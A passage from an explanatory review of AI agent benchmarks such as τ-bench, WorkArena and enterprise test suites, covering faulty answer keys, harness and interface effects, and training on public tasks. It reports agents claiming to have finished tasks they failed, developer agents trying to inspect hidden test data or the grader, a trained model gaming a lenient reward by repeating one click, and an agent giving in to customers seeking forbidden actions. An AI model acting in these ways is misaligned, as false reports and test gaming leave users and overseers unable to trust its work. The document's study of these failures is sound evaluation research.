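Agents sometimes passed the faulty tasks. On Princeton's website, 13 agents average a 44% success rate on all 50 tasks and 62% on the 26 without known faults. If both averages come from the same runs, the agents passed the 24 faulty tasks about 25% of the time. This is consistent with ambiguous instructions, which lower pass^5 more than the ordinary success rate. Part of the inconsistency that researchers measured on the original airline tasks therefore came from the tasks.

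The corrected 40.0% may be slightly too high. The researchers looked first at tasks with low success rates, so any sound task they removed by mistake was probably a hard one. They also considered only failed runs, so runs wrongly graded as passes stayed in the results.

Even with the tasks fixed, the score doesn't fully measure how well an agent follows rules. In 13 of the 25 sound tasks, the customer is instructed to push for something the policy forbids. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had about the same pass^5, but GPT-4 Turbo gave in to the customer roughly four times as often.

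### Scores before and after the corrections

Cuadron and colleagues had already published a corrected version of both original domains, τ-Bench Verified, in December 2025. They reviewed every task by hand, fixed the answer keys and added details that were missing from the customers' instructions in 31 of the 50 airline tasks and 53 of the 115 retail tasks. One customer, for example, wanted to pay with "the credit card" but had two cards on file, and the grader accepted only one. The researchers estimate that the faults had limited agents to about 70% on airline tasks and 92% on retail tasks.

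They ran three models on the old and new versions, three times each, with Claude Sonnet 4 as the customer:

| Agent | Airline, original | Airline, corrected | Retail, original | Retail, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45.3% | 78.9% | 77.1% | 81.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3% | 72.1% | 73.3% | 82.3% |
| Qwen3-Thinking-235B | 49.3% | 58.5% | 64.3% | 66.9% |

GPT-5 went from last to first on the airline tasks. With 150 runs per score, the standard error is about 4 points, so its six-point deficit on the original tasks could be chance, but its gain of almost 34 points is too large for that. An agent that follows the policy closely loses the most points when the answer key violates the policy, which may be why GPT-5 gained so much more than Qwen3. Kirgis and colleagues used the same idea when they searched for tasks on which better agents did worse.

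Some of the gain may come from easier tasks rather than fairer ones, because a customer who knows which card to use is easier to serve than one whose instructions don't specify a card.

Sierra corrected its own version in March 2026, when it released τ³-bench. Sierra says many of the revisions came from Amazon's audit and others from outside contributors, including Anthropic. Future AGI's *What Tau-Bench Actually Measures* reports more than 75 task fixes. The fixes removed wrong actions from answer keys, clarified instructions, corrected impossible requirements, and specified what the customer should do if the original request fails. The 2024 code now carries a warning that its tasks are out of date.

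Sierra's announcement has no scores from before and after the fixes. Amazon's results are the closest substitute, though Sierra's corrections may differ from Amazon's.

Another problem with the original tasks was leaked answers, which reviewing the answer key could not reveal. Princeton's older leaderboard, *TAU-bench Airline*, removed one agent's results in December 2025 because the agent's file of worked examples contained tasks from the test.

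In August 2026, three IBM researchers published *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Koren, Bar-Haim and Goldsteen, 2026), in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 rated all 50 of τ³-bench's airline tasks from 1 to 10. Claude's ratings averaged 3.5 for how well the expected behavior suits the customer's request and 5.3 for how well it agrees with the policy. GPT-5.4's averaged 4.5 and 3.8, in the same order. These averages are about as low as those for tasks that small Llama models had generated.

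This is weak evidence that many errors remain, because the models were prompted to penalize missing steps, and the expected behavior in τ³-bench usually gives only the outcome, such as whether the agent should approve a cancellation. The two models also disagreed about whether the tasks scored lower on the customer's request or on the policy. To validate the method, the researchers compared the models' ratings with one person's ratings of 50 generated tasks, none from τ³-bench.

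Their finding on coverage is easier to interpret. Only 31% of the policy's rules by Claude's count, or 46% by GPT-5.4's, came up in at least three tasks where the customer's request would break them. An agent could ignore any one of the other rules with little effect on its score.

### A permitted route that the answer key missed

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it described a τ²-bench run in which a customer wanted to change a basic economy booking. The airline doesn't allow changes to basic economy flights, so the benchmark's answer key listed refusal as the correct response. But the policy does let customers upgrade to a different cabin, where they can change flights. Claude upgraded the booking and then changed the flights, and the run was graded as a failure.

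Under the written policy, Claude's workaround should have counted as a success. The policy was all the agent had to tell it what the airline wanted, and both steps complied with it. τ-bench's creators accept a similar workaround in their own example, where the agent cancels a basic economy ticket within 24 hours and books a new one. Cuadron and colleagues read the policy the same way as Claude, and their notes on another task call for an upgrade to economy first.

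An agent can't be expected to tell which gaps in the rules are deliberate. An airline may sell basic economy cheaply because customers can't change their plans, so it might still object to an agent that shows every unhappy customer a way around the rule. The airline could fix this by rewriting the policy.

Kirgis and colleagues discuss the more general question of whether "a win is a win" when an agent succeeds in an unforeseen way. They argue that a benchmark should predict how an agent will behave in use, so how it reaches a result matters as well as the result itself. This is a good reason to record the workaround in Claude's run and let the company decide whether it wants such behavior, but not to grade a permitted action as a mistake.

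Amazon's corrected tasks handle some of these cases by listing several acceptable outcomes. In one task, a customer books a new flight and is entitled to three free bags. The original answer key accepted only a booking with no bags, so an agent that added the free bags failed. The corrected version accepts either. For a booking with three passengers, it accepts zero, three, six or nine bags.

Such a list covers only the outcomes somebody thought of. Claude's solution would have needed a new entry, so someone has to keep reading failed runs as agents get better at finding new ones.

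### Wrong fails on web and desktop tasks

*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) audited 150 recorded failures from five benchmarks in which agents operate websites or desktop software. GPT-5.5 and a Claude Sonnet model read every run, including the screenshots. Two groups of people then reviewed all 74 runs on which the models disagreed and 30 on which they agreed.

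The audit, published in July, found that 23 of the 150 fail verdicts (15.3%) were wrong. In 16 runs the agent had done the task correctly, and in seven the task was broken.

| Benchmark | Failures audited | Correct run graded as a failure | Broken task |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld (desktop software) | 57 | 8 | 2 |
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 |
| VisualWebArena (web tasks with images) | 23 | 3 | 0 |
| AssistantBench (questions about the open web) | 23 | 0 | 5 |
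| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0 |

In one WebArena run, the agent listed exactly the five book recommendations the user wanted and still failed. One OSWorld task was to display the battery percentage on a virtual machine that had no battery. On AssistantBench, agents ran into search engines that no longer worked and human-verification pages.

WorkArena had no wrong verdicts, although one of its 24 runs was unclear. Its goals specify every value that its validators check, so the grader is unlikely to fail a correct answer. But with only 24 runs, the true share of wrong fails could be as high as about 12%. The L2 dashboard tasks that no model completed in Lù and Reddy's tests also suggest that parts of WorkArena++ are faulty.

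In one genuine WorkArena failure, the agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the page continued to show "No Results". Repeating an action that had no effect was the most common pattern in the audit, accounting for 36 of the 122 genuine failures (29.5%). The WorkArena++ agent that kept clicking a search box in 2024 failed in much the same way. Dong and colleagues suggest that a simple program could detect this by looking for repeated actions on an unchanged page, but they haven't tested one.

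The 15.3% is a rough estimate. The true rate could be anywhere from 10% to 22% by the usual statistical margin, and the reviewers often disagreed. On the 104 runs that both models and both groups of people labeled, the share of verdicts they judged wrong ranged from 7.7% for one model to 20.2% for one human group.

The audit also can't show whether the benchmarks are too strict overall, because it left out successful runs. WebArena's grading, for example, rejects some correct answers, but Zhu and colleagues found that its text matching also accepts some wrong ones, which inflates agents' scores by 5.2%.

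Failures caused by benchmark errors matter more as agents improve, because they make up a larger share of all failures. Suppose five of 50 tasks are impossible. If an agent passes 20 tasks, the impossible ones account for one in six of its 30 failures. If it passes 40, they account for half of its 10 failures.

### Why do airline scores stop near 80%?

On November 20, 2026, GPT-5.1 had the best score, 80.0%, on OpenRouter's leaderboard for τ²-bench's airline tasks. Of the other 140 entries, 83 scored between 70% and 80%.

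The leaderboard's order has little to do with how capable the models are in general. In a copy from October 22, Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, has 71.1%, which is above GPT-6 Astra at 68.0% and not far below Claude Opus 5.5 at 75.5%. The settings may explain some of this. GPT-6 Astra wrote about a tenth as much per task as GPT-5.1, which suggests it did much less reasoning. Small models may also have trained on the tasks, which are public.

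OpenRouter appears to use Amazon's corrected version of the tasks, so the known faults in the original tasks are probably not the explanation. Its data service labels the tasks "tau_bench_verified_airline", and "Verified" is Amazon's name for the corrected version. The scores also support this, as shown in the table, which compares Amazon's results with those in the October copy.

| Agent | Amazon, original tasks | Amazon, corrected tasks | OpenRouter, October 2026 |
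|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45.3% | 78.9% | 68.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3% | 72.1% | 68.0% |
| Qwen3-Thinking-235B | 49.3% | 58.5% | 62.0% |

All three of OpenRouter's scores are closer to those on the corrected tasks, so OpenRouter almost certainly uses a corrected set, probably Amazon's. The scores wouldn't match exactly even on identical tasks, because the simulated customers differ.

Most models' scores vary by two or three points between runs. GPT-5.1 scored 77.1% in October and 80.0% a month later, so its lead over the next two dozen entries means very little. But this noise would push some scores up and others down, so it can't explain why so many models stop at about the same level.

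**Refusal tasks.** Kang and colleagues counted 24 refusal tasks. An agent that passed all of them and only half of the other 26 tasks would score 74%, and passing three more would raise its score to 80%. Agents of quite different ability therefore score within a narrow range. OpenRouter acknowledges this high floor and says it runs the test to compare companies that host the same model, rather than to compare models.

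**Remaining faults.** If the tasks are Amazon's, the five that only the Princeton team flagged may still be faulty, which could lower agents' scores by up to 10 points. The grader still rejects correct amounts in an unexpected format. The simulated customer, played by Gemini 2.5 Flash, sometimes ends the conversation early or keeps it going until the agent reaches the limit of 200 steps, which counts as a failure. In the 2025 audit of a different simulator, the simulated customer made critical errors in 13% of airline conversations. Together, these problems could account for most of the missing 20 points.

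Agents also fail on sound tasks. According to Princeton University, even the best of 13 agents failed about one run in six on the 26 tasks without known faults. In tests by Kang and colleagues, GPT 5.4 had so much trouble with tasks requiring a change that faulty tasks are unlikely to be the only cause.

The scores most likely cluster because models get easy credit for refusals, while the remaining faults and the simulator limit how high they can score. If the failures were mostly real mistakes, the gap between a 9-billion-parameter model and the best models of 2026 should be much wider. The leaderboard gives only overall scores, so it is still unknown how many of the top models' failures are real. Results for each task would help show which are. If nearly every model fails the same few tasks, someone should check the answer key for those tasks before blaming the agents.

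## How interface, agent software and training change a score

A change in the interface, the agent software or the model's training can move a score by more than the gap between competing models, even when the tasks and grading are sound.

### Browser, terminal and ready-made functions

Bechard and colleagues describe three agents that each had to order an iPad Pro in ServiceNow. One had 83 ready-made functions, but none could place an order, so it filed a support ticket instead. Another used a browser and got lost in the catalog's nested pages. The third used terminal commands to send requests directly to ServiceNow's API. Its first requests had misplaced quotation marks and wrong addresses, but it tried other addresses, saved the order details in a file and completed the order.

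The ServiceNow researchers tested all three kinds of agent on 330 tasks, ten from each of WorkArena's 33 templates. They first adapted the tasks so that agents could do them without a browser. Agents no longer started on the right page, and the request named the list or form they needed. The original filtering tasks required the agent to display a filtered list, but in the adapted version it could reply with a web address that opens the list.

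The table gives success rates on these tasks, with the average cost per task in brackets. The last column shows results from a follow-up test in which the agent had a single general function that could send any request to the API.

| Model | 83 ready-made functions | Browser | Terminal | One general function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11.5% ($0.76) | 72.4% ($4.49) | 73.6% ($0.78) | 72.6% ($0.17) |
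| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16.1% ($0.66) | 77.6% ($4.21) | 79.1% ($1.94) | 79.5% ($0.22) |
| GPT-5.4 | 18.5% ($0.14) | 69.4% ($0.54) | 77.0% ($0.20) | not run |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14.2% ($0.10) | 62.1% ($0.68) | 78.5% ($0.10) | not run |

For the two Claude models, the terminal's lead over the browser is small enough that it could be due to chance. Browser agents cost two to seven times as much as terminal agents because they process a long page description or a screenshot at almost every step.

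The ready-made functions came from an unmodified open-source package, which had no function for 210 of the 330 tasks, including every catalog order. Even on the other 120 tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 30.0% with these functions, compared with 80.8% in the terminal, often because a function let it fill in only some of a form's fields. The general function removed nearly the whole gap, so the problem was the narrow design of these functions rather than function calling itself. This problem doesn't arise in τ-bench, because its functions cover every change in its answer key.

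The interface matters even more for smaller models. Gemma-4-31B, an open model, completed 20.3% of the ServiceNow tasks in a browser and 48.5% in a terminal. It was 42 percentage points behind Gemini 3.1 Pro in the browser and 30 points behind in the terminal.

### What the terminal makes easier

The next table averages the four models' success rates for each type of task.

| Task | Browser | Terminal |
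|---|---|---|
| Fill in a form | 67.0% | 89.0% |
| Order from the catalog | 90.6% | 96.1% |
| Sort a list | 62.5% | 75.4% |
| Filter a list | 70.0% | 76.7% |
| Find a page | 52.5% | 70.0% |
| Answer from the knowledge base | 90.0% | 87.5% |
| Read a dashboard | 36.2% | 39.1% |
| Act as another user | 95.0% | 0% |

The terminal agent's lead over the browser agent is statistically significant for forms, orders and sorting. An agent in a terminal can send all of a form's values in one request, so it doesn't have to deal with hidden tabs or pop-up calendars. It used about 42,000 tokens per form task, compared with 513,000 for the browser agent. To filter a list, it writes the conditions into a web address instead of using the filter panel, which every agent failed to operate in 2024.

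Dashboards remain difficult for agents. A terminal agent can't see the chart, so it has to recalculate the figure from the underlying records, and rounding may make its result differ from the chart's. But browser agents, which can see the chart, did no better, so the interface is probably not the main obstacle.

The terminal agents could not act as another user, which an administrator can do in a browser by selecting that person's name from a menu. The agents called what looked like the right API endpoint and received a success response, but nothing changed because ServiceNow stores the switch in the browser's cookies.

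An agent with both interfaces could in principle choose the better one for each task. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 55 tasks only in the terminal and 51 only in the browser, so choosing the right interface every time would have given 89.1%. That target is probably too high, because two runs with the same interface would also solve somewhat different tasks by chance. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 had both interfaces, it scored 72.1%, no better than with either one. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 83.0%, the highest score in the study.

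Performance on individual types of task could also be unreliable despite a high average. In the terminal, Claude Opus 4.6 completed all ten instances for 40.6% of the templates. Requiring success on all ten is stricter in one way than τ-bench's pass^k, because the details change from one instance to the next. The checks also miss some side effects. One agent passed despite creating two records when the task required one.

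These results don't remove the need for browser agents, since many programs, unlike ServiceNow, have no suitable API.

### Does a "think" function help?

τ-bench's optional "think" function, which did not help the function-calling agents of Yao and colleagues in 2024, only gives the model a place to write down its reasoning between other function calls.

Anthropic repeated the test in 2025 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and got a different result. On the airline tasks, the success rate rose from 37.0% to 57.0% when the agent had the function and a prompt with examples of how to reason about customers' requests. On the retail tasks, the function alone raised the rate from 78.3% to 81.2%. Anthropic reports pass^k up to $k = 5$, so it must have run each task at least five times. With five runs per task, the airline gain is more than four standard errors, but the retail gain could be chance.

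The examples, rather than the function, may explain most of the agent's improvement in the airline test. With the function alone, the agent improved much less, and Anthropic didn't report a run with the examples alone. The examples were written for the airline's rules, so a company with other rules would have to write its own.

The two findings therefore conflict less than they seem to. In both tests, the function alone had little or no effect clearly beyond chance in the published figures. The large gain came from a newer model with instructions on how to use the function. Anthropic has since added a note recommending Claude's built-in extended thinking over the function in most cases. A harness feature can thus raise the scores of one generation of models and be unnecessary for the next.

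### Scoring the model and harness together

*EnterpriseClawBench* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 combinations of harness and model on office tasks. The tasks come from real requests that employees at an AI start-up made to an agent between March and May 2026. Most require a finished file, such as a spreadsheet or a slide deck. Software checks whether the right kind of file exists and opens, and a language model grades its quality. The main comparison uses 120 tasks that people checked, and scores run from 0 to 1.

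The choice of harness can matter far more than the choice between two strong models. The best combination, GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex, scored 0.663. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored between 0.62 and 0.64 in three harnesses but only 0.458 in a fourth, Hermes. According to the researchers, Claude models often test their surroundings, run scripts and repair their own mistakes. Hermes more often blocked these steps until someone approved them, or cut off long outputs, so some runs ended without a file. On a larger set of 852 tasks, all run in one harness, GPT-5.5 led Claude Sonnet 4.6 by 0.017.

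The exact scores are less certain. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was also the grader, and its grades for visual work did not agree with people's. On 24 examples, it tended to rank higher the work that people ranked lower. The tasks come from one company, which has not released them because they contain internal documents. The problem with Hermes is still unlikely to be a grading error, because a missing file is easy to verify.

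### Training a model to operate ServiceNow

Researchers can also raise a score by training the model for the benchmark. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a program assigns each attempt a reward, and training makes the better attempts more likely. Two projects, one on WorkArena and one on τ-bench, used a method called group relative policy optimization. It compares the attempts in a group with each other. If attempt $i$ receives reward $r_i$, its advantage is

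$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

Suppose two of eight attempts succeed, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. The mean is 0.25, so each success has an advantage of about 1.7 and each failure about −0.6. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, no attempt is better than the others and the model learns nothing from comparing them, so it learns most from tasks it sometimes completes.

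Zhuang and colleagues trained WorkForceAgent-R1 by rewarding single steps on WorkArena. They created ten new configurations for each of the 33 tasks, had OpenAI's o3-mini alter them so that they differed from the test, and recorded the oracles completing them. During training, the model sees a page and the earlier actions and predicts the next action. It earns 1 point if its action matches the oracle's exactly, or 0.1 if only the type of action matches, such as a click on the wrong element. It earns another 0.1 for the correct format and loses 0.9 if it writes anything after the action.

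The researchers trained three sizes of Qwen2.5, an open model, and compared reinforcement learning with training that only imitates the oracle's steps:

| Model size | Before training | Imitation only | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 2.6% | 26.6% | 36.9% |
| 7 billion | 9.4% | 27.3% | 39.6% |
| 14 billion | 23.8% | 30.2% | 46.8% |

The largest model's score on filtering rose from 0% to 25.2%, but its score on forms rose only from 28.6% to 30.6%. Forms need some of the longest sequences of actions, so a small chance of error at each step adds up. The reward also counts only the oracle's route as correct, so an agent that reaches the right page another way earns little.

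More generous partial credit made training worse. When the researchers rewarded actions for resembling the oracle's text, the model learned to repeat `click('a324')`, the most common action in its prompts, on every task. This earned an average reward of almost 0.6.

The trained 14-billion-parameter model scored higher than GPT-4o's 42.7%, but GPT-4o had not been trained on these 33 kinds of task. Zhuang and colleagues tested their model only on new instances of the same tasks, and acknowledge that it may do less well on other websites.

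### Training a model to serve τ-bench's customers

*MUA-RL* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) rewarded whole conversations instead. Its Qwen3 models first learned from about 2,000 example conversations in nine other settings, then practiced on τ-bench tasks with GPT-4o as the customer. They earned 1 point for completing a task and nothing otherwise. The researchers dropped τ-bench's requirement that the agent tell the customer certain facts, because this requirement made correct function calls harder to learn.

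The training set had 115 retail and 50 airline tasks, the same numbers as the public test, so the researchers almost certainly trained on the tasks they tested on. Each model attempted every task 200 times in training, eight times in each of 25 rounds. The largest model, with 32 billion parameters, raised its score from 47.6% to 72.6% on τ-bench's retail tasks and from 18.5% to 46.5% on its airline tasks.

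To find out whether the gains carry over, it helps to look at a version that skipped the example conversations and had only the practice on τ-bench:

| Test | Before training | After practice on τ-bench |
|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench retail | 50.2% | 61.6% |
| τ²-bench airline | 23.5% | 41.0% |
| τ²-bench telecom | 24.8% | 28.1% |
| Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, multi-turn | 19.6% | 19.3% |

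The model improved by 11 points on the retail tasks in τ²-bench and by 18 on the airline tasks, which are revised versions of tasks it had practiced. It gained 3.3 points on the telecom tasks, which were new to it, but with four runs per task this could be chance. It gained nothing on the Berkeley test, which uses entirely different functions. The full training did raise the Berkeley score to 28.4%, but most of that increase came from the example conversations.

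The model may have memorized answers, or it may have learned the shop's and the airline's rules, which would be useful to a company that wanted an agent for exactly those rules. Either way, its τ-bench score after training is poor evidence of how well it would serve another company.

Zhao and colleagues described their training data openly. Any developer could have trained on the same public tasks, perhaps unintentionally, because the tasks are online and models learn from large collections of web text. An outsider can't tell from the final score alone whether this happened.

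### Rebuilt companies and hidden tasks

Sierra and Princeton addressed this problem in September 2026 with a benchmark in which an AI agent must build a customer service agent. Sierra's *Hyper-𝜏-bench* introduces the benchmark, and *τ^τ-Bench* (Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) gives the details. A coding agent, called the developer, receives a company's records, such as handbooks, call transcripts and spreadsheets. In some tasks it can also question a simulated client who knows rules missing from the records. It has eight hours to build an agent that runs on models from a fixed list and stays within a budget. The finished agent serves simulated customers whom the developer has never seen.

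To limit memorization, the researchers renamed the original shop and airline, replaced every value in their policies, and changed the databases, records and tests to match. If the public airline charges $50 for an extra bag and the rebuilt one charges a different amount, a developer that relies on memory will build an agent that charges the wrong price. Developers also work without internet access, and a second set of 53 tasks remains private. The researchers left the telecom and banking values unchanged because they had seen much less memorization there.

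New values don't remove every advantage, because a model that knows the public airline may still know to look for restrictions on cheap tickets. Researchers could measure how much memory contributes by running the same finished agent design on the original and rebuilt versions.

The score subtracts a penalty for overspending. If the finished agent costs $c$ per conversation on average and the budget is $b$, then

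$$\text{score} = \max\left(0,\; \text{success rate} - \max\left(0,\; \tfrac{c}{b} - 1\right)\right)$$

One developer's agent succeeded in 49% of its test conversations but cost three times the budget. The penalty was 2, so it scored zero.

Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code was the best developer, with 23.9% over 53 tasks. Its agents scored 72.8% in the shop and 55.9% at the airline but 5.9% at the bank, which accounts for 35 of the tasks. Sierra compares the 23.9% with 82.2% for "an engineer with deep context" working with a model. That engineer was one of the benchmark's creators and had the correct rules, which the AI developers had to discover, so the gap doesn't measure how much an ordinary engineer would help.

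Here too, the harness sometimes made little difference. Kimi K3 scored 16.1% in one coding harness and 17.9% in another, a gap that could easily be chance with one attempt per task. The design of the finished agent had a much larger effect. In a separate telecom test, one line of advice to sort requests by purpose and review function calls raised a developer's score from 31% to 67%.

Developers also looked for hidden test data or tried to inspect the grader in 17% to 42% of runs, depending on the harness. None succeeded, because the researchers had kept the answers out of the developers' workspace.

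### When are two scores comparable?

Gemini 3.1 Pro, working through a browser, scored 79.4% on WorkArena's tasks in Lù and Reddy's tests and 62.1% in tests by Bechard and colleagues. Both teams used 330 instances of the same 33 templates, but Bechard and colleagues adapted the tasks and checks and used a different harness. The published scores can't show which of these differences caused the 17-point gap, and Bechard and colleagues warn against comparing their results with other WorkArena scores.

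For a fair comparison between models, everything else should match. A report therefore has to state:

- the version of the tasks, any tasks left out or changed, and whether the model trained on them
- the model that played the customer, with its prompt and settings
- the harness, including the interface, functions, prompt, memory, reasoning setting and step limit
- the number of runs per task, and whether they repeated the identical task or used new instances
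- the cost per task, including failed runs and the simulated customer

Cost often limits the number of runs. Bechard and colleagues spent about $8,650 on one pass through all their main tests, which covered ServiceNow and two other platforms. Browser agents accounted for $6,115 of that. Rather than repeat every test, the researchers repeated the ServiceNow tests three times with one model, whose success rates had standard deviations of 0.5 to 1.4 points. That range helps readers judge whether a one-point lead could be chance variation.

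## Workplace demands the three benchmarks leave out

A fair comparison between two agents still covers only the kinds of work in the test. WorkArena, WorkArena++ and τ-bench leave out much of what makes office work hard, such as records that change without the agent's knowledge and jobs that require several unrelated programs. Agents often score much lower on newer benchmarks that test these demands.

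### Changes the agent doesn't see

In a large company's software, one change to a record can automatically trigger others. *World of Workflows* (Gupta, Li et al., 2026) describes an agent that has to assign two devices to an employee who already has three. The employee has the clearance level both devices require, so both assignments look fine. But assigning the fourth device triggers a workflow that lowers the clearance of anyone with more than three devices. The lower clearance triggers another workflow, which takes away any device that requires a higher level. The agent sees only that its function calls succeeded.

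ServiceNow has hidden workflows built in, but agents can complete WorkArena's tasks from what they see on the pages. τ-bench has no hidden workflows.

Gupta and colleagues at Skyfall AI also built their test on ServiceNow, with 55 active workflows and more than 4,000 business rules. In 50 of their tasks, which average 13 steps, the agent had to reach a goal without breaking a stated constraint. The researchers ran each model both with only the responses to its function calls and with those responses plus a log of every value that had changed.

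| Model | Goal reached | Goal reached, no constraint broken | The same, with the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 22% | 2% | 14% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 38% | 6% | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 32% | 4% | 30% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 26% | 8% | 14% |

Without the log, Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached the goal in 16 of the 50 tasks but broke a constraint in 14 of them. With the log, it completed 15 tasks without breaking a constraint. It could often respect the constraints once it saw the side effects, but it still failed 70% of the tasks.

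Companies may not be able to give their agents such a log, because logs are expensive to keep and often require special access. Logs are also long. One change to an incident produced 88 entries in four tables, and giving Claude Sonnet 4.5 the log doubled its cost to $3.60 per task. The models could not reliably predict the side effects instead, with accuracy below 30% in a separate test.

These models date from late 2025, so newer ones may do better. The researchers also designed the tasks around hidden effects, so the scores don't measure how often an agent would encounter these effects in ordinary office work.

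### Many linked records

An agent may have to follow a chain of records to find a single value. *EnterpriseOps-Gym* (Malay, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which the agent has to email a customer about an open case. The case doesn't include an email address, but it refers to a contact, which leads to a user account that has the address. The agent also has to attach a help article and label it "suggested", because the company's policy requires that label for articles found by automatic search. The agent in the example labeled the article "resolution" and never found the address.

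A benchmark from ServiceNow researchers has 1,150 tasks in eight areas, including HR, IT service and email. Its database has 164 tables, and the average task involves about 25 of them. By the researchers' count, τ-bench has three tables and WorkArena has seven.

The benchmark also has 512 tools, but agents in the main test received only the ones they needed, which made the test easier than choosing from all 512. Adding up to 15 irrelevant tools hardly changed Claude Sonnet 4.5's score. That suggests a few distracting tools are not a problem, but it is weak evidence about how agents would cope with hundreds.

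Claude Opus 4.5 had the best score on EnterpriseOps-Gym in March 2026, at 37.4%. In July, Artificial Analysis' *EnterpriseOps-Gym-AA* (2026), an independent version with a different harness, reported 51% for Claude Fable 5. Artificial Analysis' *EnterpriseOps-Gym-AA Benchmark* still listed that as the highest score in early December, when it also covered GPT-6.2 Astra. The next two models were within about a point of the top score. Top scores that stay this close together for months may indicate faulty tasks, as on τ-bench's airline tasks, but there seems to be no published audit of this benchmark.

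In July, Claude Fable 5 passed 79% of the individual checks but 51% of whole tasks. The average task has about five checks, and the agent has to pass all of them to pass the task.

### Long jobs across several programs

WorkArena++ workflows can take dozens of actions, but they stay inside ServiceNow. *SaaS-Bench* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that use a browser on 106 tasks in 23 open-source business programs, including ones for accounting, personnel and project management. All but seven of the tasks involve at least two programs, and most take more than 100 steps.

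In May 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 tied for the best result, each completing four tasks (3.8%). With partial credit, Claude Opus 4.7 earned 43.9% of the available points.

A single early mistake can ruin much of a long task. In one task, Claude Opus 4.6 had to create a customer called Arcturus Digital in an accounting program, then add invoices and a payment. The agent also entered the name of the contact person, Elena Vasquez, so the program created a private customer under her name, and the agent attached all the invoices to that customer. A report then listed "Elena Vasquez (Arcturus Digital)" with the expected balance of $55,000, and the agent concluded that everything was correct.

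The grader searched for a customer called Arcturus Digital and found none. The agent lost 10 of the 33 points, one for the missing customer and nine for the missing invoices, payment and balance. Six of the nine models tested on this task failed to create the company as a customer, and the other three made mistakes in the invoices or payments.

Shi and colleagues attribute the low completion rate to the number of checks. If an agent had an independent 95% chance of passing each of 12 checks, it would complete about 54% of tasks ($0.95^{12}$).

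Small improvements on each check can therefore greatly raise the completion rate. But the checks are not independent, as the Arcturus task shows. If they were, an agent with a 44% chance of passing each one would complete about 0.03% of tasks with ten checks. Claude Opus 4.7 completed far more than that, so its failed checks were concentrated in some tasks.

There seem to be no later scores for SaaS-Bench, but agents have improved quickly on similar work. *OSWorld2.0* (Yuan, 2026) has 108 workflows on websites and desktop software that take people a median of about 1.6 hours. GPT-5.5 leveled off near 13% in June. On Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard, Claude Opus 5 now completes 44.3% of tasks in full and scores 77.7% with partial credit. OpenAI reports 72.6% for the newer GPT-6 Astra, probably with partial credit.

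The 3.8% figure is therefore very likely out of date, but the 44.3% figure can't replace it because SaaS-Bench may be much harder. GPT-5.5 completed only 1.9% of SaaS-Bench's tasks.

### Keeping information confidential

A τ-bench agent can get full credit even if it tells one customer another customer's address, because reading a record doesn't change the database and the final database is still correct. In WorkArena, the agent talks only to the user who gave it the task, so it never has to withhold information from anyone.

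CRMArena-Pro, from the software company Salesforce, simulates a company's customer records with invented data. Agents forecast sales, sort service requests and prepare quotes, and the test also measures whether they protect personal data. Gupta and colleagues criticize it because its agents only read records and never change them. This limitation matters less for testing confidentiality, since an agent can leak data by reading and repeating it. Salesforce's overview gives no confidentiality scores.

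EnterpriseOps-Gym has 30 impossible tasks, including requests that would break rules on who may see certain data. In March, the best model declined 53.9% of the impossible tasks without changing anything it shouldn't. This figure also covers tasks that were impossible for other reasons, such as a missing tool.

Agents can also reveal information by sharing a file too widely. In another EnterpriseOps-Gym task, the agent shares a folder of financial records with two outside auditors, whose access must end on February 28. The grader confirms that the auditors can view the folder, but the checks Artificial Analysis lists don't include the end date, so an agent that gave them permanent access could apparently pass.

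### Reporting work that was never done

Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* opens with a hotel guest who asks a travel company's agent for a quiet room. The agent looks up the booking and says it has added the request, but the booking's list of special requests is still empty.

τ-bench would fail this agent, but it would also fail one that admitted it couldn't add the request. For the guest, the difference is important, because someone who knows about the problem can still call the hotel.

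ThinkingBox, released in August 2026, has 507 tasks at five invented organizations, including an insurer and a bank. Microsoft ran 12 models 20 times on each task and compared the final records with the expected ones. GPT-5.4 did best, succeeding in 65.4% of its runs. It completed 91.1% of the tasks at least once but only 25.3% in all 20 runs.

Microsoft also sorted the failed runs by cause. In 77.5% of them, a function call or lookup failed and the agent didn't recover. In another 12.1%, the agent made a wrong change. An agent can claim success after any kind of failure, so these categories don't show how often that happened.

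The *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard* from Zapier, a company that connects businesses' programs to each other, gives figures for how often agents report finishing tasks they failed. In one analysis, a Claude Opus model did so in 72% of its failures, GPT-5.4 in 84% and a Gemini model in 91%. Newer models may do this less often, but Zapier doesn't give figures for them.

An agent can notice a mistake and still give a false report about it later. In a SaaS-Bench task, Claude Opus 4.6 saw that it had dated a bill March 19 instead of March 20. It opened the bill to correct the date, then moved on to the payment without checking whether the correction had worked. At the end of the run, 86 steps after noticing the error, it reported that the bill was dated March 20, but the date was still wrong. Shi and colleagues recommend that agents read a record again after changing it, which would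 have caught this error in a few more steps.

### Unfamiliar tasks

Companies need agents that can handle work they weren't trained on. The tasks in all three benchmarks are public, so a model may have trained on them. Zapier's AutomationBench has 600 public tasks for research and scores agents on a separate, private set.

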